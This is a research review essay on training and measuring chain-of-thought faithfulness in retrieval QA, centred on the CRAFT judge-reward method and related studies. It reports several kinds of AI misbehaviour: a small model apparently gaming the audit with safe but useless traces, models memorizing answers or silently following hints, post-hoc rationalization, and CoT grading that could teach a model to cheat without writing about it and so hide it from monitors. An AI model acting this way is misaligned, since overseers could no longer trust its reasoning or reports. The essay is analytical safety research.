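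### Most of the improvement comes without the judge

Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model in each format with and without the judge's audit score as a reward. On MuSiQue, in the format with all four fields, Faithfulness was 58.47% before training, 81.96% after training without the judge's reward, and 83.87% after training with it. The judge's reward therefore accounts for 1.91 of the 25.4 points gained, or about 8%. Training with it takes nearly two and a half times as many GPU-hours as training without it.

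Four of the formats include reasoning, and each was tested on three datasets, giving 12 comparisons. The judge's reward raised Faithfulness by 1.49 to 2.31 points and exact-match accuracy by 1.57 to 2.02 points. It helped in every comparison, but the comparisons come from only four pairs of trained models, so one lucky training run could improve three results at once.

A gain of this size matters more where few traces fail. On HotpotQA with all four fields, 3.69% of traces fail after training with the judge, so a gain of at least 1.49 points means the judge's reward removed more than a quarter of the failures. On MuSiQue, the reward removed about a tenth of the failures.

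The judge's reward had a much larger effect in the earlier version of the paper. MuSiQue Faithfulness rose from 58.25% to 71.20% without the reward and to 80.35% with it, so the judge contributed about 9 of the 22 points. Liu and colleagues called the reward "essential for faithfulness". That version used a different judge, Qwen3-Max, and gave partial credit for answers that shared words with the correct one. Either difference could have affected the result, but the current figures don't support calling the reward essential.

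The other rewards can improve audit results in several ways. The share of MuSiQue traces with the correct format rose from 90.90% to 97.70%, which could explain a few points. Rewarding a good document list should also help with the citation check. But Faithfulness rose from 68.47% to 84.60% even in the format without a list of cited documents, where the only other rewards are for format and answers. The judge's reward adds at most 2.31 points, so those two rewards must have added at least 13.8.

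Rewarding correct answers may improve reasoning because MuSiQue's filtering leaves few shortcuts, so the most reliable way to answer correctly is to work through the hops. Alternatively, the judge may be more lenient when the answer is right, in which case Faithfulness would rise with accuracy even if the reasoning hadn't improved. Annotators could check for this leniency by comparing the judge's mistakes on right and wrong answers.

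Ordinary fine-tuning on example outputs from the same training data didn't have this effect. In the three formats with fewer fields, it lowered the 7B model's MuSiQue Faithfulness by 8 to 11 points and its accuracy by 5 to 8 points.

CRAFT training also improved results on MultiHopRAG, whose news articles weren't in the training data. Faithfulness rose from 19.02% to 48.73% and accuracy from 56.59% to 63.45%, but more than half of the traces still failed. The paper gives no MultiHopRAG result for a model trained without the judge's reward, so it's unknown how much of the improvement came from that reward.

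### When correct answers teach poor reasoning

Rewarding only correct answers doesn't always lead to sound reasoning. Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models this way and tracked the faithfulness of their reasoning without rewarding it (*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, 2026). An LLM judge labeled each response as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, depending on whether the reasoning contained what was needed to justify the answer and was consistent with it. This criterion is close to CRAFT's answer check.

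In one experiment, the models trained repeatedly on the same eight mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 updates and had gained 10.8 points by then on MATH-500, a separate set of problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B took 170 updates to get that close to its own highest reward, and gained 32.1 points. The judge also rated the reasoning behind Llama's correct answers as much less faithful than the reasoning behind Qwen's. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorizing answers.

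Their experiment with wrong labels supports this. They replaced the correct answers to some training problems with the model's most common wrong answer. Llama's training reward followed nearly the same curve whether none or 90% of the problems had wrong labels. A model that can learn wrong answers as easily as right ones can't be relying much on valid reasoning, since no valid derivation leads to a wrong answer.

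CRAFT's results are compatible with this. Its models train on each of 20,000 questions about once, so they have little chance to memorize answers. They also all belong to the Qwen family, which did better in mathematics in the other study. The two studies suggest that training for correct answers can produce sound reasoning when the model has suitable prior training and enough varied questions.

The link between faithfulness and learning was less clear outside mathematics. On science questions, all the models had a high share of aligned reasoning, and on graph problems, Llama and the math-specialized Qwen were about equal. Only a combined measure, the variety among faithful responses, identified the best learner in all three subjects. A high share of faithful reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has learned something it can apply elsewhere.

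Rahman and colleagues also tried to improve faithfulness before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. The model trained on full traces reasoned more faithfully and generalized better, especially after extra training on mathematical text. But full traces also teach a model to reason at much greater length, so the experiment doesn't establish that it generalized better because its reasoning was more faithful.

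### High Faithfulness with no correct answers

The strangest results in the CRAFT paper come from its smallest model, which has about half a billion parameters. After training with the judge, it had these results on MuSiQue:

| Fields in the trace | Correct format | Exact match | Word overlap with the correct answer (F1) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited documents, reasoning, answer | 97.20% | 0.00% | 2.94% | 90.76% |
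| Plan, reasoning, answer | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 41.18% |
| Reasoning, answer | 99.60% | 0.00% | 2.15% | 85.43% |
| Answer | 100.00% | 23.87% | 33.30% | None |

In the first format, the 0.5B model gets no answers exactly right but has higher Faithfulness than the 7B model (82.49%). It also has 0.00% exact matches on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with Faithfulness of 83.78% and 89.38%. The model can learn to answer, since it gets nearly a quarter of the MuSiQue questions right when it writes only an answer.

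The appendix doesn't explain the high Faithfulness. The closest comment is about the format with only reasoning and an answer, where Liu and colleagues write that the model "learns the schema without learning correct answers". That describes the result but not why the judge passes so many of these traces.

The model may have learned to write traces that pass the audit without answering the question. It could copy a true sentence from a document, cite the document, and repeat the sentence as its answer. Such a trace would pass the citation, answer and claim checks. Long copied answers would also explain why the model's answers share some words with the correct ones but never match them exactly.

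The reward would favor this behavior in a weak model. A safe trace earns 1 for the audit and 0 for the answer. A serious attempt earns *p* + *q* on average, where *p* is the chance that the answer is right and *q* is the average audit score. If the format and document scores are the same either way, a serious attempt earns more only when

*p* + *q* > 1.

Before training, the 0.5B model got 1.30% of HotpotQA questions right in this format, so its serious attempts would have needed an average audit score above 0.987. The 7B model got 34.24% of MuSiQue questions right, so its serious attempts would have needed only a score above 0.66. The same reward could therefore push the small model toward safe traces and the large one toward serious attempts.

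A second hypothesis is that the judge did little to cause the small model's fixed pattern of words. If all eight traces in a group have the wrong answer, their answer scores are equal and cancel out when GRPO subtracts the mean. At a success rate of 1.30%, only about 10% of groups would include a correct answer. In the rest, the model could improve its reward only through the other scores, and it might settle into a fixed pattern even without an audit. Liu and colleagues trained only the 7B model without the judge's reward, so their results can't distinguish between the two hypotheses. Publishing twenty of the small model's traces would probably help more than further statistics.

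Results for the format with a plan but no cited documents suggest that the judge itself makes mistakes on such text. None of the 0.5B model's MuSiQue traces had the correct format, and none of its answers shared a word with the correct one, so many of the traces probably had no usable answer. The judge still passed 41.18% of the traces. A missing answer can't follow from the reasoning, so a careful reader would probably have failed most of them.

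The 3B model scored far lower on Faithfulness in the same format. Only 1.50% of its MuSiQue traces had the correct format, and the judge passed 0.75% as faithful, even though 31.88% of the answers were right. Liu and colleagues link the low Faithfulness to the broken format, but that can't be the whole reason, because the 0.5B model's format was worse and its Faithfulness was over fifty times as high.

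With all four fields, the 0.5B model's training and test figures are inconsistent. It averaged 0.88 on the judge's checks during training, but its Faithfulness on MuSiQue afterwards was only 1.11%. A trace that fails any of the four checks scores at most 0.75, so an average of 0.88 requires at least 52% of traces to pass all four. Yet the trained model wrote the correct format in only about 25% of test traces, and a broken format should give an audit score of 0. The training figure may cover only well-formed traces, or training and testing may have differed in some other way.

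Reporting the share of traces that are both correct and faithful would prevent the most misleading comparisons. In the format without a plan, that share is 0% for the 0.5B model. The 7B model has 51.31% accuracy and 82.49% Faithfulness, so its share must be between 33.8% and 51.31%.

FaithRL combines its scores in a way that gives a weak model less reason to write safe but useless traces. If the untrained model answers a share *x*₀ of questions correctly and a share *y*₀ wrongly, the reward is

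- *y*₀ for a correct answer
- 0 for wrongly declining to answer
- −*x*₀ for a wrong answer.

With *x*₀ = 0.4 and *y*₀ = 0.5, for example, a correct answer earns 0.5 and a wrong one loses 0.4. A model that keeps its old success rate averages 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0, no better than declining every time. The verifier's step scores can't raise the reward for a trace with a wrong answer, and that reward is always the lowest in its group or tied for the lowest. In CRAFT, by contrast, a good audit can raise the reward for a wrong answer above the average.

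### One judge for training and evaluation

Using the same judge for training and evaluation is circular. If the model learns the judge's biases from the reward, the judge counts the result as faithful during evaluation, and the Faithfulness score could rise with no improvement in the reasoning.

Liu and colleagues reply that training and evaluation use separate data. During training, the judge scores new traces as the model writes them. For evaluation, the finished model answers benchmark questions, and the judge scores those traces. This prevents old scores from being reused, but the model can still learn what the judge tends to score highly, and a model that has learned to sound confident will do so on new questions too.

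Their second reply, that human annotators mostly agreed with the judge, is stronger because people don't necessarily share the judge's habits. But the human comparison used traces from only one trained model, so it can't show how much of the improvement was real.

The earlier version of the paper used Gemini-2.5-Flash as a second judge to reassess every configuration, and it ranked the models in exactly the same order (Spearman correlation of 1.0). If the ranking included the models trained without the judge's reward, as "all configurations" suggests, this is good evidence that training with Qwen3-Max did more than teach the models that judge's quirks. However, matching rankings don't show whether the gains were equally large under both judges. The result also doesn't cover the judge used in the current version, which doesn't report a second judge.

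Some models were trained without the judge's reward, so their improvement can't come from learning the judge's tendencies, although the judge may still overrate them for other reasons. On MuSiQue with all four fields, circularity could therefore explain only the last 1.91 points of improvement in Faithfulness.

Exact-match accuracy avoids the problem because a program scores the answers. The judge's reward improved accuracy in all 12 comparisons, which is the best evidence that the 7B models learned something useful from it. When all eight answers in a group are right or all are wrong, the answer score alone gives GRPO nothing to compare, so the judge's reward may have helped by distinguishing between the traces. Better answers don't prove that the reasoning improved. Testing that would require a judge from another model family and human annotators to compare traces from models trained with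 and without the reward.

### Whether to reward reasoning text at all

CRAFT and FaithRL give a model feedback on what it writes before its answer. Gui and colleagues argue that rewarding only the outcome reinforces wrong steps that happen to end in a right answer and penalizes valid steps that end in a wrong one. Rewarding only the outcome also encourages guessing, because a lucky guess earns a reward and an honest refusal usually doesn't.

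The reported benefits of FaithRL also extend beyond the kind of question used in training. On two sets of mathematics problems, it raised accuracy by more than 10.8 points on average and lowered the rate of wrong answers by 8.4 points. This suggests that feedback on individual steps needn't make a model worse at answering, although FaithRL also changes the outcome reward.

According to OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, the company avoids penalizing misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that it can keep using the reasoning to detect misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. It also warns that this advantage may be fragile and that changes in training methods, data or scale could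 weaken it.

Suppose a model writes in its reasoning trace that it will cheat on a test, then cheats, and a grader penalizes the trace for the stated plan. The model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. If the grader sees only the text, both changes earn the same reward, but after the second, a monitor reading the trace would find no sign of the cheating.

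CRAFT's audit could create a similar pressure, even though it doesn't look for bad intentions. A trace that visibly omits a step in its plan fails the plan check. The model can get a higher reward by doing the missing step, or by adding a sentence that makes the trace look complete.

OpenAI discovered that it had broken its own rule to a limited extent by giving automated graders access to the chain of thought during some reinforcement learning for models it later released. OpenAI corrected the affected rewards and reported no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

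This is some evidence that a small amount of grading does little harm. It is much weaker evidence about CRAFT, where the judge grades every well-formed trace in every update. One case without clear damage also can't show how much grading would be safe.

Liu and colleagues want a 7B model to write an explanation that a reader can check against documents, while OpenAI wants to use a far more capable model's text to detect misbehavior. A model that writes private reasoning and then a separate explanation could in principle serve both purposes if the audit graded only the explanation. CRAFT's models write a single trace, so grading the explanation also means grading whatever reasoning it contains.

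Developers could also run the audit during training but leave its score out of the reward, as Rahman and colleagues did with their judge. Leaving it out would lower accuracy and Faithfulness by about two points each at 7B. But the model would get no direct reward for learning the judge's habits, and developers could treat a fall in the audit score as a warning that accuracy was rising for the wrong reasons.

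## Does passing the audit show how the model reached its answer?

Passing the audit shows little about how the model reached its answer, because very different processes can produce the same trace. For example, the sound trace about the invented Orrin Bridge names Ingrid Moe as the designer and then gives her birthplace as Denmark. One model might work through those two steps before answering. Another might pick Denmark without establishing who designed the bridge, because the question asks for a country of birth and only document 4 contains the words "born in". It could then write the same trace.

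The second model's trace has the same text as the first model's, so it passes all four checks and the judge can't tell the two models apart. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Faithfulness doesn't describe the model's "latent causal computation".

A researcher could tell the models apart by editing document 1 to name a different designer, whose birthplace isn't in any of the documents. The first model should then stop answering "Denmark", but the second would keep giving that answer. Most tests of causal faithfulness work roughly like this. Researchers change something and observe whether the answer or the trace changes with it.

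### Answers that come before the reasoning

Models sometimes settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, could predict the final answer before the reasoning began. A probe might only detect a tentative answer that the model later tests, so the researchers also altered the activity that the probe relied on. This made the model change its answer, which is evidence that the activity influences the answer.

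When the researchers pushed a model toward a wrong answer in this way, its reasoning sometimes used false premises to reach that answer, and sometimes the answer didn't follow from the premises. CRAFT's check on claims could catch the false premises, and its answer check could catch an answer that didn't follow. If a model settles on an answer early, the audit is most likely to miss this when the answer is correct, because true premises and valid steps are usually available to justify it.

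Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar for a model's decision to use a tool. In some cases, a probe of the model's internal activity could predict the decision before the first word of reasoning. Altering that activity reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

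Reasoning seems to contribute more to the answer when the question is harder. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes accurately predicted the model's answers to MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, from the start of the reasoning. A monitor that read only the text couldn't identify the answers until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, the probes were much less accurate at first and improved gradually, which suggests that the reasoning helped the model reach its answers.

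CRAFT's results show a similar contrast between datasets. On MuSiQue, the 7B model trained to write only an answer is nearly as accurate as the one that writes all four fields, so written reasoning isn't necessary for most of that accuracy. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy is 60.34% with only an answer and 78.23% with all four fields, so the trace seems to help much more. But the models were trained separately, so comparing them can't show how the four-field model answered any particular question.

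### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers record a model's answer to a question, then ask again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a causally faithful trace should acknowledge that. In an early version of this test, Turpin and colleagues found that models rarely mentioned the biasing feature in their reasoning, even when it had changed the answer (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023).

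Training for correct answers can teach a model to use hints without mentioning them. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model learned arithmetic by ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts included hints that were usually reliable. As training went on, it followed wrong hints much more often, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them. Four modified training methods made it mention the hints substantially more often.

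In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) planted words in the documents given to a model. They were repeating an experiment by Wallat and colleagues, and they added a control. They asked Qwen2.5-7B who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

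The citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of claims on four datasets. In those cases, the model seems to have chosen the citation more for its matching words than for its content. This doesn't prove that the original citation was an afterthought, because the planted words gave the model a new, though poor, source for its claim.

A raw rate can be badly misleading without a control. In one variant, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a document that the model had already cited for a different claim. The model cited this document somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without the planted words and 79% to 90% of the time with them, so the high rate with them is not evidence that they led the model to cite the document.

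Other researchers had trained three search models from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers, and these were no better overall than the original. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it doesn't rule out a smaller improvement. CRAFT also rewards choosing good documents, which might make its citations harder to move, but Liu and colleagues don't report a test of this kind.

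### Altering the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues altered the model's reasoning, for example by stopping it early, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same after a researcher removes a step, the model may not have needed that step.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two uses of such tests. Stopping the reasoning early shows whether the model needs it, while inserting an error shows whether the reasoning constrains what follows. A model that could answer without any reasoning, but would follow a wrong step when given one, could pass one test and fail the other.

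Han and colleagues built *RFEval* around inserted errors. It has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. The model first answers a problem normally. The researchers then begin its reasoning with a flawed passage that argues for a wrong answer, let it continue, and compare the two outputs. They count only cases in which the planted passage disagrees with the model's original reasoning. The model is faithful on a problem if it meets two criteria:

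- *Stance consistency*: in both outputs, the reasoning and answer keep to one conclusion, or the model explains why it changed.
- *Causal influence*: the planted passage changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

In the Orrin Bridge example, the planted passage might give Moe's training in Sweden as a reason to answer "Sweden". A model that accepts this and answers "Sweden" is faithful but wrong. If its reasoning continues to support Sweden but it answers "Denmark", it has made a *silent correction*, which fails the consistency criterion.

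A third model might point out that training in a country isn't the same as being born there, and go back to answering Denmark. The formula, read literally, also counts this model as unfaithful because its reasoning and answer match the originals, even though its response is arguably the best of the three. The score therefore partly measures how easily a planted passage can mislead a model.

Across 12 openly available models, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful. The share of faithful cases ranged from 26.06% for Magistral-Small to 73.29% for Qwen3-32B. By subject, it was lowest for code (24.18%) and mathematics (28.06%) and highest for legal questions (70.17%). Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to repair an error to finish a mathematical problem, and often does so without comment, whereas a legal question may have several defensible arguments.

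Most failures came from inconsistency after the planted passage. Inconsistency in the ordinary outputs was comparatively rare, so a text-only audit of those outputs might have found little wrong with many of these models.

Some reinforcement learning lowered the score. Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model that had gone through different training:

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
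|---|---|---|
| None | 59.33% | 65.87% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 60.05% | 61.38% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.74% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.32% | 50.93% |

They attribute the decline to rewards that depend mainly on the format and the final answer. A model that had learned to reject planted errors would also lose points on causal influence, so part of the decline could be an improvement. Only two model families were tested, so it's unclear how general the pattern is. CRAFT does reward consistency between reasoning and answer, so these results don't show that its training would have the same effect.

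Accuracy did not predict the score well. After Han and colleagues accounted for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.31. This is partly a result of the design, because a model that follows the planted passage gives a wrong answer.

Tests like this also require editing the model's reasoning, which outsiders can't do with many proprietary models. When Han and colleagues put the planted passage in the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written.

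### Human labels for single traces

Experiments on many problems can show that a model's reasoning is often unfaithful, but a user usually wants to know whether a particular trace is faithful. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful, using questions on logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions.

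The experts couldn't observe what had happened inside the models, so they looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals, and arguments that considered only the chosen answer. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.81 to 0.97, depending on the dataset, but this was measured after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve.

Some of the printed labels are hard to follow. In one trace, the model explains that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and correctly concludes that it never stood for a longer phrase. The experts labeled the trace unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the reversal is difficult to find. For another trace, the only recorded reason is that the model "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

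An LLM judge that read the whole trace reproduced these labels moderately well. Its F1 for finding unfaithful traces ranged from 41.6 to 79.2 out of 100, depending on the dataset and the model that wrote the traces. On logic and algebra, its kappa with the human labels was between 0.30 and 0.67.

The judge did worse on traces from the two stronger models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shen, Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more deceptively plausible explanations. But F1 also tends to fall when fewer traces are unfaithful. On algebra, random guessing had an F1 of 40.7 for Qwen2.5-7B's traces and 10.1 for GPT-4o-mini's.

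The judge usually matched the experts' labels better than Lanham-style interventions did. Inserting mistakes, for example, had an F1 between 15.4 and 66.7. Shen, Wang and colleagues take the judge's closer match as evidence that judges are better at detecting unfaithfulness. But the experts based their labels on the same text the judge read, and they didn't observe the model's hidden process. The comparison therefore shows that judges are better at reproducing human readers' impressions, but it can't show which method is better at detecting that process.

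The experts' labels also measure something different from CRAFT's audit, because a trace that contains a mistake can still count as faithful if it seems to show how the model went wrong. The experts labeled traces unfaithful less often when the answer was correct (23%, or 185 of 790) than when it was wrong (52%, or 204 of 393).

### Three rates from the same traces

Even when researchers agree on the experiment, they can get very different rates from the same traces. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave 12 openly available models 498 questions with five types of hint. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then used three methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

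- A program that searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the traces.
- The same program, with a panel of three LLMs to assess the traces in which it found nothing, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The differences come largely from what counts as an acknowledgement. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also chose B. The program counts this as faithful because the trace mentions the hint, but Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because the trace presents the answer as the result of independent analysis. That analysis may well be a rationalization, since the model gave a different answer without the hint, but a reader at least learns of the professor's opinion.

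The second and third methods disagreed much more about some hints than others:

| Type of hint | Program and LLM panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Unethical information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Question metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| What the grading system expects | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

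For opinions, the panel method accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only two that the panel method rejected, a split too one-sided to come from random mistakes.

Young reports an overall rate of 74.4% for the phrase search alone, but the rates for each type of hint imply about 82%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The figures for the other two methods are consistent, and the error doesn't affect the 13-point gap between them.

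The method also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel method and seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods gave 94.8% and 74.8%. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but it used a different prompt and version of the model.

Results diverge even further when the experiments differ. Sonnet's judgements ranked gpt-oss-120b second of 12 models in Young's study, at 84.9%, but *RFEval* ranked it second from last of 12, at 27.50%. Both results could be right, because a model can readily acknowledge a hint and still respond inconsistently to a planted error.

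A single published faithfulness rate therefore describes a model, a test and a judge together. CRAFT's 83.87% on MuSiQue is close to the 84.9% for gpt-oss-120b, but the two figures aren't comparable because they measure different properties. Young recommends that researchers publish the judge's full prompt and report a range of results from at least two methods. The range would show how much a result depends on the method, but not which method is right. Young's study has no human labels, and even human readers could judge only the text.

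### When a text-only audit is enough

A reader who only needs to verify an answer doesn't need to know how the model reached it. If document 1 names Moe as the designer and document 4 gives her birthplace as Denmark, the answer is well supported even if the model guessed it first. Mathematicians often suspect a theorem is true long before they can prove it, and that doesn't weaken the proof.

Wallat and colleagues describe systems that write an answer first and then look for sources to cite. These citations can't be causally faithful, because the sources had no influence on the answer. Such systems can still be useful, since a reader can open the sources and check whether they support the answer.

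A text-only audit is also easier to use because it requires only the trace the reader has, without access to the model's internal activity or permission to edit its reasoning. It is probably the right kind of test for someone checking a factual answer against a few documents.

But the audit is enough only if the cited documents settle the question. Suppose document 6 gives Moe's birthplace as Sweden. A trace that cites only documents 1 and 4 would still pass all four checks, and a reader who opened only those documents would miss the conflict. A model that chooses its answer before writing its reasoning may be especially likely to omit such evidence. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, one-sided explanation was the most common sign of reasoning written after the fact, accounting for 42% of those cases.

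Wallat and colleagues raise a related concern about law and medicine, where the documents are complex and it can take expertise to tell whether they support a claim. Readers without that expertise may trust an answer because it has citations, even though they can't check them properly.

A text-only audit isn't enough when the reason for a decision matters in itself. A model that ranks job applicants could mark someone down because of their name but explain the ranking with qualifications copied accurately from their application. The trace could still pass every check. To detect this, an employer would have to change only the name and see whether the ranking changed.

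The audit also can't show that a monitor would see a model's real intentions in its reasoning. Developers who want to fix a model's mistakes need causal tests too, because improving the search for document 1 won't help a model that cites that document but never uses it.
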